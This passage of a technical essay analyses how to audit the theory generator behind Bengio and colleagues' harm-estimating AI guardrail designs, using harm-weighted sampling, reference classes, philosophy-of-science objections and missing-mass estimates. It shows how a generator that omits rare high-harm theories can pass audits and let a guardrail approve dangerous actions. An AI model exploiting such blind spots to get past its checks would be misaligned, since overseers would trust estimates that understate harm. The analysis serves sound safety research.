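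Election auditors score partial errors too. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes an audit that drew batches of ballots with probability proportional to the largest error each could contain. The auditors divided the error they found in each batch by that maximum and called the result the taint.

### Improbable theories that carry most of the harm

An error bound of one percentage point is of little use if the event is a catastrophe. Suppose 99.5% of the posterior weight is on theories that give a proposed action a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, while one theory with weight 0.5% gives it a 90% chance. The weighted average is about 0.45%, and nearly all of it comes from that one theory. If the generator omits the theory, the estimate drops to one in a million.

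The error is less than half a percentage point, as the bound requires, but the estimate is about 4,500 times too low. A guardrail with a 0.1% threshold would allow an action it should block. An audit by posterior weight is also unlikely to give much warning. A generator that made this omission on every question would have a miss rate of 0.5% and would pass a 299-item audit 22% of the time.

Ratios also matter in LawZero's own design. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues set the guardrail's threshold on the log-odds of harm compared with withholding the output. The omission above shifts the log-odds of catastrophe by 8.4 but hardly changes its absolute probability.

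The remedy is to draw theories in proportion to posterior weight times predicted harm. Let $p_T$ be the weight of theory $T$, $q_T$ the probability of harm it implies, and $H=\sum_T p_Tq_T$ the full probability of harm. The auditor draws theory $T$ with probability

$$r_T = \frac{p_T q_T}{H}.$$

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability of $T$ given that the harm happened. A harm-weighted draw therefore selects the improbable theory described above more than 99.9% of the time, so a generator that always omits it would almost certainly fail on the first item. In the three-theory example, such a draw selects C 94% of the time, compared with 20% for a draw by posterior weight.

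The chance of a miss on one question is now $h$, the share of the harm probability that comes from omitted theories. The kept theories contribute $(1-h)H$, and rescaling can only increase this, so the reported probability $K$ satisfies

$$K \ge (1-h)H, \qquad\text{or}\qquad H \le \frac{K}{1-h}.$$

If the omitted theories supply at most half the harm, the full probability is at most twice the reported one. After 300 clean items, the average of $h$ is at most about 1%, so by Markov's inequality $h$ exceeds one half on at most about 2% of questions. The factor-of-two bound therefore holds on at least about 98% of questions.

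This version gives every proposed action the same influence on the miss rate, including actions with almost no risk. The auditor can instead draw each question with probability proportional to its frequency times its full probability of harm. The miss rate is then the share of expected harmful outcomes that comes from omitted theories. This suits an auditor who wants to limit total harm, but a generator could miss all the harm from many low-risk actions and still pass if a few dangerous actions account for most of the expected harm.

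Harm-weighted audits are poor at detecting missing theories that imply safety. Theory A accounts for only 2.6% of the harm in the three-theory example, yet omitting it nearly doubles the estimate. An auditor who also wants to prevent needless blocking should run a second audit by posterior weight.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that also uses the product of weight and harm but doesn't average over theories. It selects the theory with the largest product and blocks the action if that theory's probability of harm is too high. The paper assumes that the data are independent draws from one source and that the true theory has some prior weight. With enough data, the true theory then has the largest posterior weight. Since the selected theory has no more weight than the true theory but at least as large a product,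 it must imply at least as much harm.

This guardrail can be far more sensitive to omissions than an average is. In the three-theory example, it selects C and gives a 90% chance of harm. Without C, which holds 20% of the weight, it selects B and gives 2%. In the catastrophe example, the estimate falls from 90% to one in a million when only 0.5% of the weight is missing. The proof still holds if false theories are missing, but it requires the true one. Bengio and colleagues used only 1,024 possible reward rules in their experiment, few enough to consider in full, and they list efficient search for a cautious theory as an open problem. Harm-weighted draws are well suited to testing such a search because the theory the search must find is also the one most likely to be drawn.

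### Where the auditor gets the weights

Both audits need posterior weights for the reference theories, including those the generator omits, and the harm-weighted audit also needs each theory's probability of harm. An omission auditor has no record that lists these values in advance, whereas an accountant can read a transaction's reported value from the ledger before the audit starts.

If the system's own estimator supplied the numbers, the audit would depend on a component whose errors it may need to expose. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues say that the inference machine may help compute the posterior by estimating how probable each theory makes the data. They expect it to underestimate this probability for theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. A generator trained toward that posterior would propose such theories too rarely, and an audit using the same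 posterior would rarely draw them.

Suppose theory C should get 20% of the weight on every question, but the estimator gives it 1% and the generator never proposes it. The true omitted weight is 20%, but the audit's miss rate is 1%, so the generator has a 5% chance of passing all 299 items. If the estimator gives C only 0.1%, that chance rises to 74%. The more the estimator underweights C, the less likely the audit is to detect that C is missing.

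Errors in predicted harm have a similar effect. If the estimator gives C the right weight but a 1% probability of harm instead of 90%, C's share of the harm-weighted draws falls from 94% to 15%.

Human experts or a separately trained model could supply the weights instead. They may also misjudge some theories, but they are less likely to misjudge the same ones as the estimator. If no theory's true weight is more than $B$ times the weight they give it, the true omitted weight is at most $B$ times the audit's bound.

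The auditor can also sample theories without using posterior weights. If each question has ten reference theories, drawing one at random gives each a 10% chance. A theory's posterior weight can't exceed 100%, which is ten times that chance, so 300 clean items bound the average omitted weight at about 10% under any posterior.

Checking all ten theories on each of 300 questions gives a much better bound. Both $w$ and $h$ are zero on a question with no omissions and at most 1 on any other, so their averages can't exceed the fraction of questions with an omission. If none of the 300 questions has an omission, each average is at most 0.99%, whatever the posterior weights and predicted harms. Checking all ten theories requires ten times as many comparisons, and a generator can fail because it missed a theory that hardly anyone believes. Experts could remove such theories from the list beforehand.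 This again relies on a judgment about the posterior, but a much rougher one.

An auditor might also concentrate on theories that seem likely to be missing. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies the equivalent choice for company accounts, where an AI system predicts how badly each transaction is misstated. In simulations with predictions within 10% of the truth, sampling transactions in proportion to value times predicted error required fewer checks than sampling by value alone. When the predictions' accuracy is unknown, Shekhar and colleagues advise sampling by value and using the predictions only to make the estimate more precise. The same caution makes sense for omissions, since a confident but wrong prediction that the generator will find a theory would keep that theory out of the audit.

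### Omitted statements in the Explainer design

The Explainer in the 2026 design proposes statements, and the Predictor estimates whether each is true. This changes what an omission does. Let $z$ be one combination of truth values for the proposed statements. For a question about $y$ in context $x$, the averaged answer is

$$\sum_z Q(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z),$$

where $Q$ denotes the Predictor's probabilities. If these probabilities are fully coherent, each term is the probability that $z$ and $y$ are both true. Adding over every combination $z$ gives $Q(y\mid x)$, the same as the direct answer, whichever statements the Explainer chose.

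Omitting a theory removes part of the average, whereas omitting a statement only makes the Predictor divide the possibilities less finely. Suppose the Explainer in the overflowing tank case never mentions whether the high-level alarm was off. The Predictor still has to consider that possibility, but it judges the alarm-on and alarm-off cases together instead of separately, and a coherent Predictor gets the same answer either way.

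Real predictors aren't fully coherent, and Bengio and colleagues accept that theirs will never be exactly coherent. Potash's experiment found small but measurable gaps between direct and averaged answers from single models. Incoherence can be much larger when a system combines several models. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) took the probabilities of three mutually exclusive outcomes from three language models. The probabilities added up to about 1.34 for the party of New York's next governor and to 0.71 for the World Health Organization's emergency declarations in 2026.

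Omissions therefore matter through the Predictor's errors. If $P$ is the correct posterior, the error of the averaged answer is at most

$$d + \sum_z P(z\mid x)\,\big|Q(y\mid x,z)-P(y\mid x,z)\big|.$$

Here $d$ is the total variation distance between the Predictor's probabilities for the statements and the correct ones. The sum is the Predictor's average error about $y$ after it assumes particular truth values for the statements. A good statement reduces this sum by making $y$ easier to predict once its truth value is assumed. If only theories A and B are on the list, a Predictor that makes no mistake about either can err only when both are false. Its answer is therefore off by at most 20 percentage points, as in the older design.

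Adding a statement can also make the answer worse. Suppose a safety valve works with probability 90%, and an action causes harm with probability 10% if the valve works and 100% if it doesn't. The correct probability of harm is 19%. Suppose a Predictor gives 19% when the valve isn't mentioned, but assigns a 99% probability to the valve working. If the Explainer adds a statement about the valve, the Predictor's answer would change to 10.9%.

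A count of missing statements is therefore a poor measure of error for this design. The auditor can instead compute the answer from the Explainer's own list, add a missing reference statement, and compute it again. The size of the change is a loss between 0 and 1, so the earlier bound with a tolerance applies. If no answer changes by more than one percentage point across 300 independently drawn questions, the average change over the whole pool of questions is at most 1.98 percentage points. A list of five statements has only 32 combinations of truth values, and adding one statement makes 64, so the auditor can calculate both answers without sampling.

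A small change doesn't prove that the answer is right. The Predictor may have learned too little about the added statement to use it, perhaps because the Explainer failed to propose it during training. Bengio and colleagues partly guard against this in Requirement 4.6, which says that whenever a query involves someone asserting a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its statements. For example, if an investigator's report blames a switched-off alarm, the Predictor has to estimate whether the alarm was off, as well as explain why the investigator wrote that it was.

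The requirement covers hypotheses already asserted in the data. For a new hypothesis, the Predictor must either rely on the Explainer to propose it or generalize from related statements. To learn which new hypotheses the Explainer omitted in training, an auditor would have to sample the proposals it made during training. The Explainer may have learned to propose a hypothesis only late in training, after the Predictor had missed most of the practice with it.

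## Why the bound stops at the reference class

Every bound so far comes from hypotheses the auditor could draw, and the auditor can draw only from the reference class. Weighting the draw by posterior or by harm doesn't help, because a hypothesis outside that class has no chance of being drawn under any weighting.

### Two generators that no audit can tell apart

Suppose a generator $G$ proposes every hypothesis that matters, inside or outside the reference class. A second generator, $G'$, runs $G$ and replaces every proposal outside the class with a blank. $G'$ does exactly as well as $G$ on the hypotheses in the class and misses all the others.

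An audit item checks only whether one listed hypothesis appears among the proposals. Both generators therefore have the same chance of passing every item, and the audit results have the same distribution for both.

Now suppose an auditor has a procedure that turns these results into a 95% upper bound $U$ on the omission rate outside the class. For $G'$ that rate is 100%, so a valid procedure has to return 100% at least 95% of the time. Because the results have the same distribution under $G$,

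$$\Pr_{G}(U = 100\%) = \Pr_{G'}(U = 100\%) \ge 0.95.$$

The procedure must give the useless answer of 100% just as often for a generator that misses nothing. The argument doesn't depend on the number of items, so auditing a million of them would not help. The answers given the other 5% of the time are uninformative too, since an auditor could achieve the same guarantee without auditing anything, by reporting 100% at random 95% of the time and zero otherwise.

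The audit cannot help a Bayesian tell $G$ from $G'$ either. Any audit result is equally probable under both, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. An auditor who starts with odds of 70 to 30 in favor of $G$ still has those odds after a million clean items.

Someone who read the raw proposals would notice the blanks. They might also find a sound theory that nobody had listed, which would be good evidence that the generator can go beyond the reference class. But finding one theory doesn't show how many other unlisted theories the generator missed. It could have missed none or thousands, so the omission rate outside the class could still be anything from zero to just under 100%.

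A generator that finds every hypothesis on a list has probably learned something general, since it would be odd for its skill to end exactly where the list does. How far the skill extends beyond the list depends on how the list was compiled. If the list contains only textbook explanations, the generator may well be able to find only textbook explanations.

### How much the outside can add

Let $s$ be the share of the hypotheses that matter, weighted by how often they come up in use, that lies outside the class. The total omission rate is then

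$$\theta_{\text{total}} = (1-s)\,\theta_{\text{in}} + s\,\theta_{\text{out}} \le (1-s)\,u + s,$$

where $u$ is the certified bound for the class and 100% is the only available bound for the rest. (This assumes that the audit draws listed hypotheses in the same proportions as real use.) With $u = 1\%$ and $s = 20\%$, the limit is 20.8%.

| Share outside the class | Limit when $u$ = 1% | Limit when $u$ = 0.1% |
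|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

In the last row, ten times as many clean items lower the limit by less than one percentage point. An auditor who has a 1% certificate and wants a total of at most 5% needs evidence that $s$ is at most about 4%.

The audit provides no estimate of $s$, because every item it tests comes from inside the class. An auditor who finds an unlisted hypothesis can add it to the class and test the generator on it, but $s$ then becomes the share outside the enlarged class, which is just as unknown. Statistical estimates of the unseen share need further assumptions and other data, such as overlaps between separate lists.

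Assuming that the generator misses everything outside the class may be too pessimistic, depending on who wrote the list. Suppose 100 hypotheses matter and the generator misses 20. If the list's author finds 80 of the 100 and has no tendency to share the generator's gaps, the list would on average include 16 of the missed hypotheses and 64 of the others. The audit's miss rate would then be 16 out of 80, or 20%, which is correct even though the list is incomplete.

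If the list author overlooks the same 20 hypotheses as the generator, the audit finds no omissions. If the author lists four of the 20 and 76 of the others, the audit finds a miss rate of 5%. An audit therefore understates the generator's omissions most when the reference class has the same gaps as the generator.

### Where the hypotheses come from

| Source of the class | What it samples | Whose blind spots it inherits |
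|---|---|---|
| Formal enumeration | Everything a chosen language can express, up to a size limit | Those of whoever chose the language |
| Historical theories | Ideas that somebody proposed and published | Past researchers, referees and editors |
| Expert panel | Ideas that current specialists think of and will defend | The profession, and whoever picked the panel |
| Other AI models | What models trained on similar text tend to produce | The models' training, and often the generator's too |
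| Theories published after the cutoff | What researchers published in a short recent period | Current research fashions and the AI tools researchers use |

Formal enumeration can produce a complete list of hypotheses, but only of those that a given language can express. In one task from Chen and colleagues' benchmark, a hypothesis is a logical formula that predicts an offspring's trait from the same trait in its two parents. A program can list every formula up to a given depth that fits the observations. If temperature during development also affects the trait, no formula on the list includes it, because the language has no symbol for temperature. A generator could recover the whole list without ever proposing temperature as a cause.

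Historical theories are easy to collect, but publication has already filtered them. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, write that publishing favors conclusions over the work behind them, positive results over negative ones, and ideas that fit the prevailing theory. In research on solid battery electrolytes, for example, several groups may screen and abandon the same family of materials without publishing the failure. To show that this filter can remove useful results, they cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses outdid experienced chemists at predicting how to make new vanadium selenite compounds.

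They also recall Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which an established theorem ruled out for periodic crystals. Other scientists were hostile for several years. A reference class taken from the textbooks of the time would have left out the explanation that was eventually accepted, that the crystals were quasi-periodic. A language model trained on those textbooks would probably have the same gap, and an audit of it against that reference class would have found no omissions.

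Experts can add ideas that never reached print, but they share a training and a profession. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, argues that science became less open to unorthodox theories as it became a paid profession in the nineteenth century, began to rely on peer-reviewed grants after the Second World War, and then moved toward very large projects. A gentleman amateur could pursue an eccentric idea without risking his income, but a professional needs colleagues' approval. Stanford cites an experiment in which reviewers rated fictitious studies of conventional treatments above those of unorthodox ones, even though the evidence was equally strong.

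That experiment concerned how experts judge ideas, not which ideas they can think of, but it is a good reason not to let a panel vote on what belongs in the class. Stanford also mentions Kevin Zollman's models of scientific communities, in which more communication speeds up agreement but makes it more likely that everyone settles too early on a mistaken view. An auditor should therefore collect each expert's list before the experts confer, and keep serious hypotheses that only one of them proposed.

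### Lists written by other AI models

Using other language models to write the reference class is cheap and fast, but they may overlook what the generator overlooks. There is now a fair amount of evidence about how similar language models' mistakes are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An auditor who picks the strongest rival model to write the list may therefore pick one whose errors closely resemble the generator's.

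Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (May 2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is only rough.

Voting doesn't help much when models make similar errors, but an auditor can pool their proposals instead. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A reference class can include whatever any of the models proposes, so the relevant failure rate is the 1.6% of questions on which all 15 were wrong.

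That is a clear improvement on the best model's 9.5%, but a much smaller one than independent errors would give. Fifteen independent models that were each right only half the time would all be wrong on 0.003% of questions.

These tests had models choose among given answers or estimate probabilities, whereas a list author has to come up with hypotheses. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is closer to that task. It collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests and found that the most similar answers often came from different models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original test was too easy, because it compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request still passed the original similarity threshold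 20% to 32% of the time. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The answers contained 37 different comparisons, but 26 of these appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once. Repeatedly asking one model for a single hypothesis is therefore probably a poor way to build a reference class, and it is better to request many different hypotheses in each response.

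Bisht and colleagues ran an experiment on scientific hypotheses rather than metaphors, and found that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar ideas in two natural sciences. They suspect that training on human preferences is partly responsible, because it rewards answers that seem familiar to raters. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection also applies here unless the hypotheses were more alike than different hypotheses about the same question usually are.

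*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends looking for diversity in data, assumptions and search procedures, because several models trained on similar literature may reproduce the same consensus. By that standard, a model trained on unpublished laboratory notebooks would make a better list author than another company's chatbot.

### Theories published after the training cutoff

An auditor can also take hypotheses from papers that appeared after the generator's training ended. The generator can't have memorized those papers, but it may still have been trained on their ideas. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) describes a system that looks for research problems and hypotheses, with a freeze date of January 1, 2026. Of the 103 hypotheses it generated, 40 turned up in papers published after that date. The system may have anticipated them, or the ideas may already have been in circulation.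 *ShadowMiner v1* acknowledges that a model can absorb an idea without seeing the paper, and that a paper published after the cutoff may have an earlier preprint.

The figure of 40 out of 103 also has the wrong denominator for an omission audit. It is the share of the system's proposals that later appeared in print, but the auditor needs the share of later hypotheses that the system had proposed. A system could score 100% on the first measure with a few safe guesses and still have proposed almost none of the later hypotheses.

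Checks for leaked ideas have been reassuring but weak. *IdeaScientist* (2026) asked five models about ten later papers each and reports no reliable recall, but acknowledges that this test can't detect memory of a method or a paraphrased idea. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) found that, on tasks of similar difficulty, AI agents were not consistently better at rediscovering findings published before their model's cutoff than those published after it. The samples were small and the cutoff dates approximate, so this is evidence only against a large effect.

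Even without leaks, recent papers contain only what researchers thought of and managed to publish in a few months. Many of those researchers now use AI. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers that links AI adoption to a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics scientists study. If researchers get their hypotheses from models like the one under audit, new papers will increasingly share its gaps.

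Combining several sources reduces $s$ when their gaps differ, and an auditor who has the resources should do so. But the combined list is still a reference class, so the proof about $G$ and $G'$ applies to it unchanged.

### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar gap in inference to the best explanation, which means comparing the available explanations of some evidence and concluding that the best one is true. In *Laws and Symmetry*, Bas van Fraassen objects that "our selection may well be the best of a bad lot". Comparing explanations can show that one is better than its rivals, but to conclude that it is probably true, a person must already believe that the truth is probably among the explanations compared.

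Van Fraassen points out that the objection doesn't depend on how anyone ranks the explanations. It therefore applies to an estimator that averages over theories as much as to a person who picks one. When the generator proposes only A and B and the estimator rescales their weights to add up to 1, the result rests on the assumption that the truth is A or B. Like $s$, the prior belief van Fraassen asks for is a belief about what lies outside the list.

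Van Fraassen considers three replies. One is that people have a natural talent for finding the right range of hypotheses. We would need a reason to think this talent extends to new theories, and he finds none in evolution, which selects for past success and not for insight into subjects such as quarks. The equivalent claim about a theory generator would be that its training disposes it toward true theories, but training likewise rewards success on past examples.

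Another reply is that scientists have to choose among the theories they have. Van Fraassen answers that circumstances can force a choice but not a belief. A walker stranded in the mountains may sensibly jump a crevasse without believing she will probably make it, if staying the night is just as dangerous. A guardrail likewise has to allow or block an action using only the theories it has, but that doesn't make the average it computes from them the true probability of harm.

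The third reply is that the best explanation may not be true, but explaining the evidence well makes a theory more probable. Van Fraassen responds that many theories nobody has formulated would explain the evidence equally well, and that most of them must be false because they disagree about everything else. He concludes that, without special information about our own theory, we should treat it as a random member of this mostly false group. He thinks he knows what is wrong with this argument, but maintains that it works against people who treat inference to the best explanation as a rule.

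Later replies either change the rule or challenge the objection. *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (Davey, 2024) allows the inference only to someone who already has certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. Such beliefs usually come fairly late in an inquiry, so the rule would exclude many of the new questions for which people want a theory generator. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (Dellsén) calls replies that reformulate the rule "revisionary" and those that treat the objection as fallacious, incoherent or misguided "reactionary". A successful reactionary reply might show that the rule is not at fault when the list of explanations is bad, but it would not improve the list.

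### Unconceived alternatives

Van Fraassen's objection requires only that the truth might be missing from the list. Stanford argues from history that serious alternatives usually are missing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the argument begins with cases such as the move from Aristotelian to Cartesian to Newtonian to modern mechanics. At each stage, the evidence available also supported the next theory, which nobody had yet conceived of. Since this happened repeatedly across the sciences, Stanford infers that today's best theories probably have unconceived rivals too.

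The inference assumes that scientists today are no better than their predecessors at exhausting the possibilities. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber reply that individuals may be no better, but communities are, because they are larger and share information more easily. Stanford answers that improvement is not enough, because communities would now have to come close to considering every serious alternative. He also argues from the history of professional science that scientific communities have become more conservative.

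Dellsén takes a middle position in *Realism and the absence of rivals*: the chance that a theory has unknown rivals depends on social and historical factors, such as how a scientific community is organized. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) denies that history shows there are plausible unconceived alternatives in any particular field. It still says that defenders of current theories must show that such alternatives are unlikely, and suggests that science may produce the evidence in the long run.

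Philip Kitcher wants critics to produce an actual rival before he loses confidence in a theory. That policy is reasonable for scientists, who can revise a theory when a rival appears, but it is bad for a safety certificate, because we may discover the missing theory only when the harm it would have predicted occurs.

A figure for $s$ would have to come from investigations similar to the one at hand, rather than from Stanford's history. His cases involve fundamental theories of nature. An investigator who wants to know why a storage tank overflowed seldom needs new physics, and the missing hypothesis is more likely to be an ordinary one that no one thought of.

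### The catch-all hypothesis

Bayesians represent whatever is missing from the list by a catch-all hypothesis, which states that none of the listed theories is true. They need it because the probabilities of the hypotheses have to add up to 1. The statistician G. A. Barnard made this point in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), arguing that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data, so any assignment of probabilities has to leave room for others.

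Giving the catch-all some prior probability is easy, but updating it on evidence is hard, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. *The Appraisal of Theories* (Salmon, 1990) calls that probability "utterly intractable", since estimating it would mean predicting the future of science. Suppose the catch-all starts at 5%, and the listed theories give the evidence an average probability of 1 in 1,000.

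| Probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true | Updated probability of the catch-all |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% |

The same evidence could nearly eliminate the catch-all or make it the favorite, depending on a number that nobody can estimate.

Salmon's solution is to compare theories instead of evaluating each one alone. The intractable term appears in the denominator for every theory, so it cancels when one posterior probability is divided by another:

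$$\frac{P(T_1\mid E)}{P(T_2\mid E)} = \frac{P(T_1)\,P(E\mid T_1)}{P(T_2)\,P(E\mid T_2)}.$$

This works if the only question is which theory is better, but a guardrail also needs the probability of harm. In the three-theory example, A is favored over B by 5 to 3 whether or not C is on the list, but the probability of harm falls from 19.1% to 1.4% when C is left out.

### The no-alternatives argument

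A failed search for alternatives seems to be some evidence that few exist. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove this under certain conditions in *The No Alternatives Argument*. They ask whether such a failure supports a theory $H$, that is, whether it makes it more probable that $H$ agrees with all past and future observations.

The proof treats the number of alternatives as unknown and makes five assumptions. First, once that number is known, the failed search provides no further information about $H$. Second, the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives. Third, a failed search never becomes more likely when there are more alternatives, or less likely when the problem is harder. Fourth, more alternatives never make $H$ more likely to be right. Fifth, at least two possible numbers of alternatives have nonzero prior probability, and the smaller one makes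 it strictly more likely both that the search fails and that $H$ is right.

The result then holds for anyone who isn't already certain that the alternatives are infinite. But it guarantees only that the probability of $H$ goes up, possibly by a tiny amount. Dawid and colleagues stress a competing explanation, that the search failed because the problem is too hard for current science. The failed search may support that explanation more strongly than it supports $H$.

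The same reasoning applies to the claim that a reference class is complete. Suppose the auditor initially gives that claim a 50% probability, then searches for unlisted hypotheses and finds none. If a hypothesis is missing, the auditor will overlook it 10% of the time on an easy problem and 90% of the time on a hard one.

| Prior probability that the problem is hard | Probability that the class is complete after the failed search |
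|---|---|
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 55% |

If the problem is probably hard, a search for unlisted hypotheses achieves almost nothing. A clean audit of the generator isn't such a search, because it covers only hypotheses already on the list. The auditor needs people or systems that look for unlisted hypotheses and would have a good chance of finding them.

The argument also depends on the prior for the number of alternatives. Tushar Menon objects that the argument makes a significant difference only with implausibly tuned priors. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. Dawid and colleagues suggest basing the prior on track record, because if similar theories in the same research program have repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to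 them.

An auditor can similarly check earlier lists against closed accident investigations, recording whether the cause that investigators finally confirmed was on the list that experts wrote at the start. If it was on the list in all 60 randomly chosen cases, then with 95% confidence, lists of this kind omit the confirmed cause in at most 4.9% of such investigations. But investigators can confirm only a cause that somebody thought of, so the audit would not count an omission if both the experts and the investigators missed the cause.

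## Estimating unseen hypotheses from repeats and overlaps

The way a list of hypotheses was generated may hint at how many are missing, which the list alone doesn't show. If a generator's last fifty proposals all repeat earlier ones, it has probably run out of common ideas. If two generators working separately find mostly the same hypotheses, there may be few others left to find. Statisticians have used both repeats and overlaps to estimate what remains unseen.

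### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 proposals for one question, groups those that express the same hypothesis, and finds that 30 hypotheses appeared exactly once. The missing mass is the probability that the next proposal will express a hypothesis that hasn't appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the fraction of draws whose hypothesis appeared exactly once, here 30 out of 1,000, or 3%.

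To see why this works, let $p$ be the probability that the generator proposes a particular hypothesis on one draw. The hypothesis is absent from all $m$ draws with probability $(1-p)^m$ and appears exactly once with probability $mp(1-p)^{m-1}$. Adding over all hypotheses gives

$$\text{expected missing mass} = \sum p(1-p)^m, \qquad \text{expected fraction of one-offs} = \sum p(1-p)^{m-1}.$$

The two sums differ only by a factor of $1-p$ in each term. McAllester and Schapire show in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that the difference is at most $1/m$ for $m$ draws, so with 1,000 draws the estimate is too high on average by at most 0.1 percentage points. They also recount the method's origin in the Second World War, when German naval operators picked three-letter Enigma settings from a book and tended to open it at the same places. Alan Turing wanted to know the probability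 that the next setting would be one already seen. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

A single sample can still be well off the average. McAllester and Schapire prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the missing mass is at most

$$\frac{\text{one-offs}}{m} + (2\sqrt2+\sqrt3)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{m}}.$$

At 95% confidence and 1,000 draws, the second term is 29 percentage points, so the upper bound is 32% when the estimate is 3%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a tighter result by McAllester and Ortiz, which gives a margin of about 16 points and an upper bound of 19%. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 257,000 draws. These bounds hold for any distribution, but typical errors are much smaller. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) reports Robbins's bound of $1/n$ on the mean squared error, which implies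 a typical error of at most about 3 points after 1,000 draws.

An auditor can get a tighter bound by treating the first 1,000 proposals as a fixed list and drawing 300 more. Each fresh proposal falls outside the list with probability equal to the missing mass, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies. With 95% confidence, the missing mass is at most about 5.2% if nine of the 300 are new, and at most 1% if none is.

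### What the missing mass leaves out

The estimate predicts only what the same generator would produce next. A generator that always proposes theory A or B soon has no one-offs, so its estimated missing mass is zero. This estimate is correct, because the next proposal will be A or B, but it is not evidence that A and B are the only serious theories. A hypothesis that the generator never proposes adds nothing to the missing mass, however probable the hypothesis is. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses similar estimates and also limits them to what its own sampling process has not yet drawn.

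Hypotheses that the generator proposes very rarely also add almost nothing to the missing mass. If it proposes C once in 100,000 draws, C adds 0.001 percentage points, even if it deserves a posterior weight of 20%. The missing mass would equal the omitted posterior weight only if the generator proposed each theory in proportion to its posterior weight. The 2025 Scientist AI design aims for roughly that, but an auditor who assumed it had succeeded would be assuming much of what the audit is supposed to test.

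A low missing mass can therefore indicate either a thorough generator or a narrow one. A broad generator that keeps finding sensible new explanations has a high missing mass, so it scores worse on this measure than one that only repeats the same two ideas.

### Adding an "everything else" label

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that includes the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. It sets a threshold using calibration questions, whose right answers are known, and applies that threshold to new questions. The usual versions choose from a fixed list of answers, so they can fall short of the chosen frequency if the right answer may not be on the list. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* where half of new cases belong to a category that has never appeared. A method that aims for 90% but considers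 only known categories then includes the right answer at most 50% of the time.

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to language models in *Conformal Language Modeling*. Their method samples answers one at a time, discards poor ones and near-duplicates, and stops when the calibrated confidence that the set contains an acceptable answer is high enough. It tests each setting of its thresholds with the same binomial calculation as an omission audit.

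The method can't guarantee more coverage than the model achieves within the draw budget, which was 20 in the experiments. If the model finds an acceptable answer within 20 draws on only 70% of questions, no setting will reach 90%, and the procedure is designed to return no valid setting.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* by adding an "everything else" label, which stands for every answer the model hasn't produced. A prediction set with this label always counts as covering the right answer, so any level of coverage is possible. The label doesn't show what the right answer is, so the aim is to use it as rarely as possible.

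The method treats the model as a query oracle, which supplies samples but not their probabilities. It keeps sampling while another draw is likely to reduce the missing mass by a worthwhile amount, and it estimates that reduction after $t$ draws as $2N_2/t^2$, where $N_2$ is the number of answers seen exactly twice. Each sampled answer then gets a score of 1 minus its estimated probability, and "everything else" gets 2 minus the estimated missing mass. Low scores enter the set first, so "everything else" comes after the sampled answers and enters sooner when the estimated missing mass is high.

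To set the cutoff, the method scores the right answer to each calibration question, using the "everything else" score if the model never produced that answer. With 99 questions and a target of 90% coverage, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If the model produced the right answer on 95 questions, the cutoff falls among the scores of sampled answers, and nearly every set excludes the "everything else" label. If the model produced it on only 70, the cutoff falls among the "everything else" scores and is just high enough to include the label on 20 of the 29 questions where the model failed.

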